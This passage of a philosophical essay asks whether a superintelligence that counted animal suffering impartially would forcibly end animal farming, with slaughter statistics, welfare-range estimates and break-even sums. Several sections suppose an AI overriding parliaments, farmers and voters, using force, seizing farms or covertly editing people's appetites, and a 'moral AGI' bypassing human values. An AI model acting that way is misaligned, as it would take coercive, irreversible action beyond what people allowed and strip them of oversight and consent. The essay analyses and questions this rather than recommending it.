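# Whether a superintelligence that counted animal suffering would forcibly end animal agriculture

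## The question and the argument in seven steps

Animal agriculture, the raising of animals for meat, milk, eggs and other products, is still growing. According to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which draws on United Nations data, people slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, most of them chickens. The figure excludes farmed fish. Some people think the suffering farming causes animals is among the worst harms humans inflict. Suppose they are right, and suppose someone builds an artificial intelligence far more capable than any person, one that gives an animal's suffering the same weight as an equal amount of human suffering. Would that AI be justified in ending animal farming against the will of farmers and their customers, and would it do so?

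Most farmed animals live on factory farms, which here means farms that keep animals indoors at high density, with breeds and housing chosen for output. Factory farming has no official definition, as Hannah Ritchie explains in Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023). The closest is an American regulatory category, the concentrated animal feeding operation, which confines its animals for at least 45 days a year and holds more than a set number of them. A chicken farm counts as medium-sized from 37,500 birds, and a cattle operation from 300 cows. The criteria don't include floor space, so they don't directly measure crowding, though Ritchie expects that few large operations give their animals much room. Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered* describes how farmers routinely take calves from their mothers soon after birth,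 castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic, and raise chickens that struggle to stand.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. This excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which could do only one thing. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community, which aren't unified enough to count as single intellects. You can't have a conversation with the scientific community, for example. The paper also lists technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop, and two are relevant here. One is weaponry that could safely disarm a nuclear power, which suggests that no police force or army could protect a farm from a superintelligence. The other is fine control over human mood and motivation, which might mean it never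 had to fight anyone.

People who work on AI and animal welfare already debate a similar question. In March 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, held an *AGI & Animals Debate Week*. It asked users whether artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) would go well for animals if it went well for humans. In a live thread that week, Tremlett's *AGI & Animals Symposium* (2026), Hannah McKay of the research group Rethink Priorities described "moral AGI" as one possible route. Such a system would reach the view that animal suffering matters a great deal through its own reasoning and act on it without being asked, so it could bypass human values altogether.

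### Sentience and impartial weighing

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. The philosopher Jonathan Birch illustrates the wider idea of having experiences at all with a child chasing a ball. Both move across the field, but the chase feels like something only to the child. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch argues that brain size and intelligence are poor guides to sentience, and that it requires neither reasoning nor reflection. A hen, for example, can be in pain without thinking about her pain.

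Birch calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic, evidence-based possibility that it is sentient, and he counts every adult vertebrate as one, including all the usual land livestock. In 2024 he, Kristin Andrews and Jeff Sebo met with 39 scholars and drafted a joint statement, which Andrews reproduces in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*. It records strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates. The difference in wording matters for an argument about force, because a realistic possibility that fish are conscious is a good reason to stun them before killing them but a much weaker reason to send armed machines to a fish farm.

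Impartial weighing means giving equal suffering equal weight, regardless of which individual or species suffers it. The idea is best known from the philosopher Peter Singer, who calls it the equal consideration of interests. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, Singer concludes that when interests conflict, the greater suffering comes first, and species is as irrelevant as race or gender.

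If a hen and a man each break a leg and hurt equally for equally long, their pains count the same, though this does not make a hen the equal of a person in every respect. If the hen's pain is a tenth as intense, an hour of it counts a tenth as much, because it is less intense and not because she is a hen. Weighing their pains impartially therefore still requires knowing how much a hen can feel, and estimates of that differ enormously.

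Many people who care about animals are not impartial in this sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* describes a family of theories on which animals count, but human interests take priority when the two conflict, because humans are rational, autonomous and self-conscious. An AI with that outlook might work hard to make farms more humane, but it would be much less likely to conclude that it should coerce people for the sake of chickens.

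### What "forcibly" covers

The word could describe anything from a tax to a gunboat, so it helps to separate four degrees of force.

The mildest form of coercion is a tax. Denmark has agreed to tax the greenhouse gases that cattle and pigs emit, starting in 2030, and a steep enough tax would push some farmers out of business without banning anything. The second is legal prohibition with penalties. Birch argues that a ban on octopus farming would be proportionate, and anyone who broke such a ban would face a fine or prison. The third is compulsory purchase or seizure, where an authority takes the farm or the herd without the owner's consent, with or without payment, much as governments take land for a motorway. The last is physical force against people who resist, which the Royal Navy used in the nineteenth century when it boarded slave ships and fought their crews.

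These degrees depend on one another. A tax works partly because officials will eventually seize the property of people who refuse to pay, and those officials can call the police. But the harm each does to people is very different, and an argument strong enough to justify a tax may be far too weak to justify an armed raid.

It also matters who applies the force. A parliament that bans cages on an AI's advice coerces farmers through ordinary law, which voters can reverse. The harder case is an AI that overrides parliament, farmers and voters together. Manipulation doesn't fit on the scale. A superintelligence that quietly edited people's appetites until nobody wanted meat would use no violence and take no property, but it would bypass their consent more thoroughly than taxation does.

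### The premises

The argument for forcible abolition goes like this:

1. Farmers raise and kill vast numbers of animals.
2. Those animals are sentient, and their suffering has real weight against ours.
3. Their lives are bad enough that ending farming would be a gain.
4. It is legitimate to add up the harms to many animals and set the total against the claims of individual people.
5. A harm that large licenses proportionate force against those who cause it.
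6. Nothing less than force would end it.
7. A superintelligence that weighed suffering impartially would act on this conclusion.

Anyone who accepts premises 1 to 6 must also accept that force would be justified. Premise 7 turns that moral claim into a prediction.

If the seven premises were independent, someone 90 per cent sure of each should be only about 48 per cent sure of all seven (0.9 multiplied by itself seven times). They aren't fully independent, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it shows how a reader can reasonably find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion.

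Committed advocates also become less confident as the claims get stronger. In a newsletter post from Anima International, an animal advocacy organisation, the writer gives their confidence in several beliefs that one might want a future AI to hold. They are 98 per cent confident that AIs should treat animals as sentient, 85 per cent that AIs should work to reduce suffering and increase happiness, and 70 per cent that AIs should work to abolish the slaughter of sentient animals for food, clothing and research. Their confidence falls by 28 points even though none of these beliefs mentions force.

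Premise 1 is the only one that hardly anybody disputes. Premise 3 is weaker than it looks, because most of these animals would never exist without farming, and that might be a loss for an animal with a decent life. The Anima International writer gives only a 10 per cent chance that hens in battery cages have lives worth living, but leaves open whether some other farmed animals do. If they do, the argument would still apply to battery farms but perhaps not to hill farms.

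Premise 4 assumes more than impartial weighing. Impartial weighing determines how one pain compares with another, but not whether a billion small pains can add up to something that outweighs one person's serious claim. A philosopher could treat hens and humans equally and still deny that such sums make sense.

Premise 5 raises the question of who judges what is proportionate. Birch proposes an informed and inclusive democratic process, such as a citizens' assembly, which would ask whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary and consistent with how society handles other cases. He is writing about welfare rules, and his procedure is for humans. A superintelligence that weighed the matter itself and imposed the result would have skipped that procedure, even if its weighing was better than ours. Some people will think this defeats the case for force,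 while others will point out that the animals have no seat in the assembly.

As for premise 6, a superintelligence would have options that today's campaigners lack. The Anima International post mentions meat grown from cells, animal bodies without brains, and conscious animals bred or engineered to enjoy life on a factory farm. Any of these might replace today's factory farming without force if people adopted them, but the premise is supported by the possibility that they wouldn't. *What could AI mean for animals?*, an essay from a newsletter on farm animal welfare, points out that the world is already rich enough to end factory farming many times over and chooses not to. If money was never the obstacle, cheaper substitutes may not be enough.

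### Whether it would be right and whether it would happen

Whether force would be justified and whether the AI would use it are separate questions, though they are easily confused. An AI could accept premises 1 to 6 and still not use force, because its makers had built it to defer to human decisions or because it followed a rule against coercing people. An AI could also use force without justification, for example because it overestimated how much shrimp suffer or underestimated how many people would go hungry.

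Whether force would be right depends on premises 1 to 6. Whether it would happen depends on premises 6 and 7, and on what the AI believes about the others. In the moral argument, premise 6 is a condition of necessity, so force is wrong if gentler means would end farming just as well. In the prediction, it is a claim about what would work. An agent that cared only about how much suffering remained might use force even where a gentler method existed, because force was quicker. Disproving premise 6 would therefore defeat the moral argument but only weaken the prediction.

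Premise 7 requires an AI to act on its values as well as hold them. The Anima International writer led a project that tested how current AI models handle animal welfare, and found that most call it an important concern when asked directly. The models differed most over whether they would stand up for animals when doing so had serious drawbacks or when the user pushed back. Chatbots answering requests are very different from a superintelligence deciding what to do about the world's farms, but they already show a gap between professing a value and acting on it.

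Some people want that gap closed, at least in general. Price and Vold, in *Living with artificial intelligence*, write that for safety's sake we should want machines to be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman, and to aim higher than people often do. They also ask whether an AI aligned with human values would eventually have to police those values. Farming is an awkward test of that hope, because most of the people who had asked for the policing would be subject to it.

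### Why the AI's concern for animals is an assumption

The definition of superintelligence does not include kindness. Bostrom held that a superintelligence could surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. In the same paper, he wrote that its designers would have to specify its original motivations. He saw no contradiction in a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible.

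Some philosophers disagree, and Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, examines two of their arguments. The first is that moral reasoning and general intelligence depend on each other, so nothing could be highly intelligent without moral reasoning. The second combines moral realism, the view that there are moral truths whatever anyone thinks of them, with moral internalism, the view that judging an act to be right brings some motivation to do it. On this argument, a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is right and be motivated to do it. Dung rejects both. In his view, the first rests on a misreading of the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, and the second assumes that internalism implies more than it does. He adds that the current state of AI research gives further reason to think a superintelligence could have bad goals.

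In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) proposes eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold, but stresses that no empirical evidence supports them. He assigns "low" confidence to the idea that morality rises with sentience, and "high" confidence to the idea that such a being would put its own needs above those of less sentient species, much as people put theirs above those of pigs.

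Evidence from humans supports the same conclusion. As the Anima International writer observes, many highly intelligent people who believe deeply in fairness and compassion give animals almost no moral weight. If intelligence reliably led to concern for animals, we would expect more of these people to have it by now. So the question is about an AI that is assumed to count animal suffering. Somebody would have to put that concern into a real AI, on purpose or by accident.

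## How many land animals are farmed, and how their suffering compares with ours

People killed 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, about 1.85 per cent more than the year before, while the human population grew by only 0.87 per cent. Faunalytics attributes the rise mostly to chickens and ducks. Slaughterhouses now kill about 4.2 billion ducks a year, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined. According to Green Queen, a food news site, people killed over 73 billion chickens and 1.4 billion pigs in 2021, along with about 320 million cattle, 500 million goats, 600 million sheep and 630 million turkeys. Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day?* (2023) estimates that people slaughter about 900,000 cows every day, enough to form a line 1,800 kilometres long if they walked nose to tail.

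If anything, these totals are low. The slaughter series in Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* leaves out animals that die on the farm from disease or accidents. It also covers only slaughter for meat, so it misses the male chicks that egg hatcheries kill soon after hatching.

### Animals alive at any time

Animals suffer while they are alive, so estimating their suffering depends on how many are alive on an ordinary day and what that day is like for them, rather than on how many die. Multiplying the number alive by the time that passes gives animal-years. A barn that always holds 20,000 chickens accounts for 20,000 chicken-years of experience per year, whether the farmer replaces the flock once or eight times a year.

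The number of animals killed each year differs greatly from the number alive at any time. A typical meat chicken lives about 42 days, so 73 billion deaths a year come to only about 8.4 billion birds alive at once. Cattle live for years, so people kill less than a fifth as many cattle and buffalo each year as the roughly 1.8 billion alive at any time. Chickens outnumber cattle by more than 200 to 1 in the slaughter figures, but by less than 5 to 1 when living meat chickens are compared with living cattle. Egg-laying hens barely appear in the slaughter figures, but the Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group that studies farm animals' pain, puts their number at about 7.5 billion, nearly one per person. Just under a billion pigs are alive at any time.

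The Sentience Institute, another research organisation, estimates that 74 per cent of farmed land animals live on factory farms. Ritchie calculates that this is about 23 billion animals at any moment, Green Queen reports, which implies about 31 billion farmed land animals in all. In the United States, nearly all meat chickens and laying hens live on factory farms.

The total of 31 billion is hard to reconcile with the species counts, in which meat chickens, hens, cattle and pigs total under 20 billion. Sheep, goats, ducks and slower-growing village chickens account for some of the difference, but the number of animals on factory farms could well be closer to 16 billion than 23 billion.

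### Hours of pain

The Welfare Footprint Institute measures farmed animals' suffering in hours of pain, where "pain" means any bad feeling, including hunger, fear and frustration. Its researchers take one harm at a time, such as a broken breastbone, and split its course into stages. They use published studies to estimate how long each stage lasts and what share of that time the animal spends at each of several intensities of pain. They then multiply the hours at each intensity by the share of the flock that suffers the harm. If a condition causes 10 hours of severe pain and 70 per cent of birds get it, the average is 7 hours per bird.

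Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* describes four intensities of pain. A bird can ignore annoying pain most of the time. Hurtful pain is hard to ignore, though the bird still eats and forages. Disabling pain rules out any enjoyment. Excruciating pain is intolerable even for a few seconds, and many people who experience it would rather die.

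Breeders have selected meat chickens so strongly for growth that a bird of a modern breed weighed 4.2 kilograms at 56 days in 2005, against 1.8 kilograms for a 1978 bird and under a kilogram for a 1957 one. Their muscle grows faster than their bone, so many of them go lame. Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment* compares fast-growing breeds with breeds that take 56 days instead of 42 to reach the same weight. Switching to the slower breeds would spare each chicken at least 33 hours of disabling pain (with a range of 13 to 53), 79 hours of hurtful pain and 25 seconds of excruciating pain, which are cuts of 66, 24 and 78 per cent. These figures imply that a conventional chicken has about 50 hours of disabling pain, 330 hours of hurtful pain and half a minute of excruciating pain in its six weeks of life, during which it is awake for perhaps 700 hours. Pains from different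 causes can overlap, so the real time in pain may be shorter than the sum of these figures.

The 50 hours include a share of the pain suffered by the chicken's mother. Birds that grow this fast would become obese and sicken before they could breed, so farmers keep the breeding hens hungry, sometimes feeding them only every other day. The institute estimates that hunger causes each of these hens at least 2,000 hours of disabling pain, which adds about 14 hours to the total for each of the roughly 140 chicks she produces.

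Hens in cages live longer and accumulate more pain. A hen in a conventional cage has 430 to 450 square centimetres of space, less than a sheet of A4 paper. Over a laying period of 40 to 60 weeks, she spends about 431 hours in disabling pain and about 4,050 in hurtful pain. Most of this comes from deprivation rather than injury. Three quarters of the disabling hours come from having nowhere to build a nest, and more than half of the hurtful hours come from having nowhere to forage. Broken breastbones add about 900 hurtful hours. If wanting a nest is not as bad as a fresh fracture, the hen's disabling hours fall to about 107.

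Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework* tested how reliable these figures are. Three animal welfare scientists who were new to the method redid four of the institute's estimates from the same published evidence, and their answers overlapped poorly. In most cases, a value inside one scientist's 95 per cent interval was more likely than not to fall outside another's, which suggests that all of them were too sure of their numbers. They agreed more about short, severe harms, such as electrocution at slaughter, than about chronic ones.

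The institute's estimates were usually on the low side. It reported more total pain than the other scientists for only one of the four harms, and the difference was small. But one of its low estimates was for heat stress in slower-growing chickens, and it recommends switching to those chickens, so the study can't rule out some bias towards reform. The study was also small, with only three raters and four harms.

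The Welfare Footprint Institute leaves out many harms, including infectious disease and skin burns from dirty litter, and describes its totals as minimums. Its much fuller study of egg production, *The Welfare Footprint of the Egg*, is due from CRC Press. In it, more than 60 scientists analyse 140 kinds of experience from hatchery to slaughter.

### How much a chicken can feel

The institute defines its pain categories by how much a pain takes over the animal's behaviour, so disabling pain might feel much less bad to a hen than to a person. To compare the two, we need the hen's welfare range as a fraction of a human's. A welfare range is the difference between the worst and the best an individual can feel at a given moment.

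The best-known estimates come from Rethink Priorities, where the philosopher Bob Fischer led a team that compared 11 farmed species with humans. The team calls some of its starting assumptions controversial. One is hedonism, the view that how well a life goes depends only on how good or bad it feels. Another is that the worst pain is as far below neutral as the best pleasure is above it.

Nobody can observe how intense a hen's pain is, so the team looked for proxies, traits that might go along with more intense feeling. Some are emotional, such as play and anxiety-like behaviour, and others are cognitive, such as flexible learning. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* counts 90 traits. For each species, the researchers reviewed the scientific literature and judged how likely the animal was to have each trait.

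There is no agreed way to turn a list of traits into a number, so the researchers built several models. The simplest adds up an animal's traits and compares the total with the human total. Another uses the number of neurons in the brain. A third, the "Undiluted Experiences" model, assumes that a simpler mind feels things more intensely because it has less else going on, which can give an animal a higher score than a human.

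They then allowed for the chance that the animal feels nothing at all. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* estimates the average probability of sentience at 0.925 for pigs and 0.876 for chickens. Finally, a computer simulation drew repeatedly from the range of models, traits and probabilities of sentience, and pooled the results into one distribution for each species.

The median for a pig is 0.515, so a pig's pains and pleasures would span about half the human range. The 90 per cent interval runs from 0.005 to 1.031. For a chicken the median is 0.332, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.869. The intervals are wide largely because of the choice of model. The pig's lower bound is 0.005 because the mixture includes the neuron-count model, and it would be 0.20 without it. The pig's upper bound comes from the Undiluted Experiences model.

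Rethink Priorities calls these numbers "placeholders", but the best available ones. Fischer published revised figures in *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024). They fairly closely follow a curve that would put a pig near half the human range and a chicken near a third, so the main results for land animals have probably not changed much. The estimate for shrimp rose from about 3 per cent of the human range to 8 per cent.

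A median of 0.332 means that an hour of the worst pain a chicken can feel is about a third as bad as an hour of the worst pain a person can feel. It doesn't mean that a chicken's life is worth a third of a person's. People have other things at stake, such as plans and relationships, which hedonism counts only insofar as they affect how people feel.

### The sum, and where it flips

The case for abolition relies on a calculation that combines the number of animals farmed, an estimate of their pain and their welfare range. Someone who rejects one of these assumptions can replace it and redo the calculation.

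- **Animals.** There are 23 billion animals on factory farms at any time. Nearly all are poultry, so the sum treats every one as a chicken.
- **Scale.** A human's welfare runs from −0.5 at the worst to +0.5 at the best, a range of 1. A chicken's runs over the same scale multiplied by its weight, *w*.
- **Average welfare.** Disabling pain sits at −0.25, hurtful pain at −0.1, and the rest of the animal's time at zero. Using the hours above and counting day and night, a meat chicken averages about −0.045 and a caged hen about −0.06. The sum uses −0.05 for all of them.
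- **People.** Eight billion people are each better off by 0.01, in every hour of the year, because they eat animal products and not whatever they would eat instead.

The benefit to people is then 8 billion × 0.01, or 80 million units. One unit is a year in which one being is better or worse off by a full human range. The harm to animals is 23 billion × 0.05 × *w*, or 1.15 billion × *w* units.

| Weight of a chicken (*w*) | Harm to animals | Benefit to people | Result |
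|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (low) | 2.3 million | 80 million | Benefit 35 times larger |
| 0.07 (break-even) | 80 million | 80 million | Even |
| 0.332 (median) | 382 million | 80 million | Harm nearly 5 times larger |
| 0.869 (high) | 1 billion | 80 million | Harm 12 times larger |

On these assumptions, the harm and good of farming balance at a weight of about 0.07, or one fourteenth, and above that farming does more harm than good. Most of the 90 per cent interval for chickens lies above this weight, but some of it lies below.

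The benefit to people is the least certain input, and no survey measures it, but 0.01 is more generous than it looks. If people spend an hour and a half a day eating, an average gain of 0.01 over the whole day means that animal products make each meal better by 0.16, which is more than the loss from hurtful pain. The verdict would change at the median weight only if the average gain were nearly 0.05, or about 0.76 during meals. Taste can't provide that much, because the best possible experience is only 0.5 above neutral, so the gain would have to come from better health, farm incomes or the value of traditions. Some people depend on animals for those things, especially in poor countries, but most of them don't eat food from factory farms.

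The animal figures can be challenged too. If only 16 billion animals live on factory farms, the break-even weight rises to 0.10. If disabling pain stays at −0.25 but is ten times as bad as hurtful pain, then hurtful pain is much milder than in the original calculation, and the break-even weight is about 0.15. With both changes, it is about 0.22, which is still below the median for chickens.

Widening the gap between the weights given to mild and severe pain can also strengthen the case against farming. Some people who make these estimates rate excruciating pain as 100,000 times as bad as hurtful pain. At that ratio, the half minute that an average meat chicken spends in excruciating pain counts for slightly more than all its other pain combined.

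The sum has limits that no choice of inputs will fix. It compares a world with factory farms to one without them but leaves out the downsides of the transition. It gives an animal that never exists a score of zero, and it assumes that many small harms can be added together. It also leaves out fish and shrimp, which are far more numerous.

### Other ways of weighing animals

Several thinkers would reject the weight of 0.332, and the break-even point shows how much each disagreement matters.

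Singer would probably say that this exercise is more precise than it needs to be. In *Animal Liberation* he grants that nobody can compare suffering across species exactly, but argues that rough comparisons are enough to condemn most of what happens on farms. He adds that understanding less can make an animal suffer more. For example, a wild animal that people catch to help it can't tell that they aren't trying to kill it.

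Singer's approach works if a hen's pain is anywhere near a person's, because about three factory-farmed animals are alive for each human being, and three lives of serious pain easily outweigh one person's better meals. It doesn't work if a hen feels a four-hundredth of what a person feels. Equal consideration doesn't settle how much pain a hen feels, so even his rough comparison depends on a view about that.

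#### Neuron counts

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's about 220 million. If we weighted suffering in proportion to neurons, a chicken's would count about 0.0026 times as much as a human's, far below break-even. An AI that weighed animals this way could be impartial and still leave chicken farms alone, at least by this calculation.

The Anima International writer discusses a more general formula, in which an animal's range is its neuron count as a fraction of a human's, raised to some power *n*. If *n* is 0, every sentient animal has the same range as a human. If *n* is 1, range is proportional to neurons, and if *n* is 2, a human's range is more than 100,000 times a chicken's. Varying *n* is one way to reach an estimate as wide as that of the writer's colleague Vasco Grilo, who puts the human range between 1 and about 100,000 times the chicken's. In the calculation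 above, the conclusion reverses when *n* is about 0.45.

The writer is 55 per cent sure that *n* is below 1. That leaves a 45 per cent chance that *n* is 1 or higher, in which case, by the sum above, the benefit to people is larger than the harm to chickens. The writer also doubts that the formula makes sense.

There are good reasons to doubt that the number of neurons in a brain measures how intensely an animal feels. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but few people think its pain matters three times as much. Men have more neurons than women on average, but nobody concludes that men feel more pain. Many neurons do things like control muscles, which has little to do with how bad a pain feels. These objections count mainly against the idea that pain is proportional to the number of neurons, and they don't show that a brain hundreds of times smaller than ours can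 feel pain a third as intense.

#### Denying sentience

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of research on AI risk, has taken a more radical position in online debates. He thinks pain matters morally only if someone is there to experience it, and that this takes a kind of self-reflection that pigs and chickens lack. On this view, a chicken's brain can process an injury and make the bird flinch without the bird suffering.

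The usual reply is that people in extreme pain don't reflect much. Someone with a kidney stone may have no thoughts about themselves, and that doesn't make it hurt less. Small babies probably have little self-reflection either, but surgeons stopped operating on them without anaesthetic. Yudkowsky could answer that a baby's brain, or an adult's in agony, still has some of the machinery for a self. Nobody has a test that would settle this, and most of the experts who have made a public statement on animal consciousness lean against his view.

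Doubt about whether animals are sentient reduces the weight given to their suffering. The Rethink Priorities figures imply that a chicken, if sentient, has a welfare range roughly 0.38 times a human's. Someone would have to be more than about 80 per cent sure that chickens feel nothing before the expected harm fell below the benefit. Yudkowsky may well be that confident. For anyone less sure, his argument reduces the expected harm but leaves it greater than the benefit.

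#### Lower moral status

Shelly Kagan accepts that animals suffer but argues in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) that the same pain can matter less when an animal has it. He proposes a hierarchy in which beings with richer mental lives have higher moral status and their interests count for more. A toothache in a person would then be morally worse than an equally painful toothache in a mouse.

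Critics ask why the ability to make plans or do algebra should make a toothache matter more, when it makes no difference to how the toothache feels. The view also has trouble with people with severe cognitive disabilities, because some of them have simpler mental lives than a pig. Kagan answers that they could have been persons, and that this raises their status. This answer seems ad hoc to many philosophers because it makes someone's status depend on a life they never had.

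A hierarchy could reverse the sum, but starting from the median, a hen's pain would have to count for less than about a fifth as much as an equal human pain. Kagan doesn't use the view to defend farming, and says explicitly that nothing in the book justifies how people treat animals now.

#### Taking our own side

Bernard Williams objected to impartiality itself. In "The Human Prejudice" he argues that preferring human beings is not like racism, because we have no standpoint outside human life from which to judge what matters. He imagines fair-minded aliens who study the Earth and conclude that it would be better without us. He thinks a human who was persuaded and joined them would have missed something. The only question left, in his view, is which side you are on. He also suggests that if we took in all the suffering in the world and acted on it, we would destroy the planet.

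Singer and others reply that loyalty has limits. Parents may spend more on their own children than on strangers' children, but they may not hurt a stranger's child to give their own a slightly nicer dinner. People also ask "Whose side are you on?" in race wars, where the answer is a bad guide to what is right. Partiality also has to be strong to change the result. At the median weight, people would have to count a human's welfare nearly five times as heavily as a chicken's equal welfare before the benefits of eating factory-farmed animals outweighed the harms.

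Williams argues that humans may favour their own kind. Even if he is right, his argument is of little use against an AI that counts animal suffering impartially, because the AI is not human and would have no bias towards humans unless its makers gave it one. If anything, it would be in the position of the aliens. His argument does give people a reason not to build such an AI, or to resist it if they do.

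## Fish, shrimp and insects, and what to do when sentience is uncertain

The sum for land animals leaves out most of the animals people farm. Fish and shrimp farms hold about 450 billion animals at any moment, roughly twenty times as many as factory farms on land, and insect farms hold tens of billions more. If all these animals can suffer, an impartial AI might care more about fish and shrimp farms than about cattle farms. But it is much less certain that a shrimp feels anything than that a pig does, so the case for abolishing these farms depends on how to act under uncertainty.

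### How many there are

Governments record farmed fish by the tonne, so nobody knows exactly how many there are. In Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year*, Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimate the number by dividing the tonnage of each species by its likely weight at slaughter. Compassion in World Farming's *The scale of fish farming exposed* (2023) reports that production grew from 9 million tonnes in 1990 to 56 million in 2019, when farms killed about 124 billion fish (78 to 171 billion). For 2022, Fishcount gives 130 billion (86 to 180 billion). The ranges are wide because farms can slaughter fish of the same species at very different sizes. For grass carp alone, the 2022 estimate runs from 1.4 to 6.2 billion.

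Rethink Priorities estimates that about 223 billion farmed fish (range 180 to 265 billion) are alive at any time. That is more than farms kill in a year, because many fish take over a year to grow and many die young. The researchers used typical values for the 92 per cent of species that had no data on age or death rates, but these make up only 22 per cent of production.

Romero Waldhorn and Autric (2022) used the same method in *Shrimp* to estimate that farms kill 440 billion shrimp a year (300 to 620 billion) and hold 230 billion at any time (150 to 370 billion). Most are whiteleg shrimp, which live about five months. According to Rethink Priorities' *Pre-slaughter mortality of farmed shrimp*, about half of farmed shrimp die before they reach slaughter age, which is around 1.2 billion deaths a day. More of them die as larvae than at any other stage.

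Insect numbers are the least certain. Rethink Priorities estimates that farms kill 472 billion black soldier fly larvae and mealworms a year, with a range of 51 billion to 2.6 trillion. About 38 billion are alive at any time. The forecast for 2033 is 4.9 trillion killed and 417 billion alive, if the companies now raising money can make a profit. These companies now sell mostly to pet food makers, but insects could become cheap feed for fish, pigs and chickens, which would help those industries grow.

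### How much they count

Multiplying the number of animals alive by their welfare range gives a rough total in human equivalents. For example, ten animals that each have a tenth of the human range count as one human. The total measures how much the animals could suffer, not how badly off they are. The medians below come from Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* and the means from *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*. Both allow for the chance that the animal feels nothing.

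| Group | Alive at any time | Median range | Total at median | Mean range | Total at mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land animals on factory farms (as chickens) | 23 billion | 0.332 | 7.6 billion | 0.326 | 7.5 billion |
| Fish (as carp) | 223 billion | 0.089 | 20 billion | 0.175 | 39 billion |
| Shrimp | 230 billion | 0.031 | 7.1 billion | 0.19 | 44 billion |
| Insects (as adult black soldier flies) | 38 billion | 0.013 | 0.5 billion | 0.044 | 1.7 billion |

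Fish outweigh land animals in both totals. Shrimp are about level with land animals at the median but exceed them at the mean, because the simulation leaves some chance that a shrimp's range is wider than a person's. The 95th percentile for shrimp is 1.149 times a person's range. This is partly due to an adjustment for how fast an animal's experience might run, based on how quickly a light must flicker before the animal sees it as steady. Some animals can see faster flicker than humans can, and the team gave about a 40 per cent chance that this ability tracks the speed of experience. An AI that maximised expected welfare would use the means, so much of its concern for shrimp would come from unlikely cases in which a shrimp's feelings are extremely intense.

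If fish, shrimp and insects are as badly off, relative to their welfare ranges, as the chickens in the earlier sum, the harm at the median rises from 382 million units to about 1.75 billion, against the same 80 million for people. This assumption is a guess, since researchers know much less about a carp's ordinary day than a hen's.

Little of this depends on tiny probabilities of sentience. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives black soldier flies about a 29 per cent chance of being sentient and silkworms about 8 per cent. The insect row is less reliable than it looks because it is based on adult flies, while farms mostly kill larvae. Silkworms, the only larvae in the estimates, have a median welfare range of 0.002. Using that figure reduces the insect total at the median to under 0.1 billion.

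The width of the range matters more than the probability of sentience. One contributor to a forum thread, *discussions of p sentience of small animals miss the point*, would take sentience for granted and study ranges instead. Using the neuron formula described earlier, with exponents from 0 to 2, the writer calculates that a programme to stun shrimp before slaughter does between about a millionth and over a million times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. Birch adds a reason to distrust neuron counts. The cerebellum, at the back of the human brain, has 69 billion neurons and the cortex has 16 billion, yet someone born without a cerebellum can have otherwise normal cognitive development.

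### Tiny probabilities and huge numbers

Expected value reasoning multiplies how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. Many people distrust it because, if the stakes are large enough, even a tiny probability can decide the matter. In Pascal's mugging, a well-known example, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to help a trillion people in return. Even if you are almost certain the stranger is lying, the stranger can promise to help so many people that handing over your wallet has the higher expected value.

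Hatcheries feed young fish and shrimp on newly hatched brine shrimp, which weigh about five millionths of a gram each, roughly as much as a nematode worm. A forum post on *the scale of animal agriculture* assumes that these hatchlings, if they feel anything, do so for about a day before being eaten. It cites estimates of 0.4 to 7 per cent for the probability that nematodes are sentient. Its writer thinks the hatchlings challenge both expected-value reasoning and the practice of adding up harms.

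One reply is that most of the animals in the table are unlike the mugger's trillion. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for putting the chance that carp and salmon are sentient below 30 per cent, or the chance for adult shrimp, crabs and flies below 1 per cent. Critics find 1 per cent absurdly high for an insect, and nobody can prove them wrong. But shrimp would drop out of the calculation only if their chance were much lower than that, and critics have no better evidence for such a low figure. If the chance for shrimp fell from about 40 per cent to 1 per cent, their total at the mean would still be about 1.1 billion human equivalents.

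A stronger form of the objection is that one unknown fact settles whether nearly all shrimp can feel. An insurer with a million policies can be sure that some houses will burn down, but large numbers give no such assurance about shrimp. If whiteleg shrimp feel nothing, sparing 360 billion of them does no good, and neither would sparing ten times as many. So a person who wants to be fairly sure of helping someone might choose hens over shrimp even if helping shrimp has the higher expected value. Defenders of expected value answer that this choice serves the helper's wish to have made a difference, which an impartial agent shouldn't care about.

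Another response is to ignore any probability below a cut-off, say one in ten thousand. This deals with the mugger, but it would let a company divide one dangerous project into a thousand smaller ones, each with a risk below the cut-off, and ignore all the risks. It is also hard to justify counting a chance just above the cut-off in full while ignoring one just below it.

An expected-value calculation that includes insects has to cover insecticides as well as animal farms. Birch cites an estimate that about 100 trillion insects live on land treated with insecticide in the United States at any one time, over 2,000 times the number on insect farms worldwide. Hardly anyone has studied which insecticides kill most painfully. An AI that closed shrimp farms on expected value alone might have an even stronger reason to take control of crop spraying, and people would be relying on those crops to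 replace the meat.

### Swapping large animals for small ones
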